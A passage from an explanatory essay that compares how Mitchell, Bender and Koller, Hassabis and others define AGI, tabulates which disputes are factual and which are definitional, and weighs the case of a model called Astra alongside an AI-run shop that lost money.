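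Mitchell's standard requires contextual understanding and much more. It also leads to the prediction that systems without bodies or social lives will keep making mistakes about everyday physical and social matters, however much they read. The hidden-constraint tests give this some support, since models did worst when the unstated fact was that something had to be physically present, like the car at the car wash. But they did very well on whether a person can carry a sofa, which is just as physical, so the lack of a body can't fully explain their mistakes.

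Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that language models handle the form of language without its meaning. She and Alexander Koller made this argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes so good at predicting the replies that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the people. It manages small talk well. Then the other person says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick, only the patterns in the messages.

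Bender and Koller define meaning as the connection between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. Text contains only the words, so a system that learns only from text can't learn the connection. Like Simon's definition, theirs requires contextual understanding to link words to things and intentions.

The octopus story has not predicted models' behaviour well. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got nonsense back, but current models can give usable advice about bears. They are trained on far more text than two castaways' letters, and many are also trained on pictures. If Bender's claim is instead about what "meaning" is, nothing Astra or any other model can do would refute it, because a skilled enough octopus would still count as manipulating form.

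### Hassabis's forecast

Demis Hassabis's view falls between those of the people announcing AGI and the people dismissing it. He told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. His estimates have moved closer quickly. In December 2025 he said five to ten years, and in May 2026 he said around 2030. He has admitted that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and economists pay attention, so the dates may not be purely a forecast.

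Hassabis usually means by AGI a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. In April he listed what was missing:

- continual learning, since models don't update their lasting knowledge from what happens to them
- memory, since they lose track of information or fail to connect details across long conversations and tasks
- reasoning, since a model that solves hard mathematics can still make elementary logical mistakes
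- consistency, since they do some things brilliantly and similar things badly

This list comes closer to contextual understanding than anything else in the debate. A system without these weaknesses would remember the garage's message the next morning and connect it with the flight, and would do so every time. Hassabis spoke before Astra came out, and Astra may have reduced some of the problems. It hasn't solved the first, because its weights stayed the same however many games it played. As head of Google DeepMind, Hassabis has a commercial reason to say that a rival's model isn't AGI yet and that AGI is nearly here.

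### Which disagreements are about facts

Much of the argument would disappear if everyone wrote out what they required.

| Who | What they require of an AGI | Does it include contextual understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman and Huang | not stated | nobody can tell |
| Chen and colleagues | almost all cognitive tasks that people can do | yes, but their evidence hardly tests it |
| Agüera y Arcas | an open-ended range of tasks, at any level | a little |
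| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | reliable competence in new situations, and goals of its own | mostly |
| Walsh | all human cognitive abilities | yes |
| Hassabis | all human cognitive abilities, used consistently | yes, including lasting learning |
| Mitchell | physical and social abilities as well | yes, and more |
| Bender | a connection between words, things and intentions | yes, but behaviour can't prove it |
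| Gopnik | nothing could qualify | the question doesn't arise |

Chen and Walsh could both be right about Astra. A model might do almost every cognitive task that people do and still fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. They would then disagree only about whether an AGI must do all such tasks or almost all of them. Brockman and Hassabis may agree about Astra's abilities. Brockman probably wouldn't claim that its weights change while it works, so they disagree about whether an AGI needs to learn in that way.

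Other disagreements are factual. Testing Walsh's challenge requires only a group of eight-year-olds, a list of things they find easy and access to Astra. Testing Mitchell's prediction requires comparing models that learned from text alone with models that also had experience with objects. Marcus and Brundage have agreed to judge their bet at the end of 2027.

In 虎嗅网, Hu Zhe argues that the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived proves it hasn't, because a real arrival would end the debate. But part of the debate is about what words mean, and AGI's arrival wouldn't settle that. Gopnik and Bender could consistently keep their positions even if a machine did everything a person does.

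Hu's better evidence is a small shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in its first four months, partly because the system fell behind with the rent and granted staff leave without thinking it through. A language model can easily explain why a shop has to pay its rent and needs someone behind the counter, but running the shop meant applying that knowledge when the rent was due or an employee asked for time off. The shop opened months before Astra's release, so its losses don't count against Astra, but giving Astra a shop to run would be a fair test of whether it does better.
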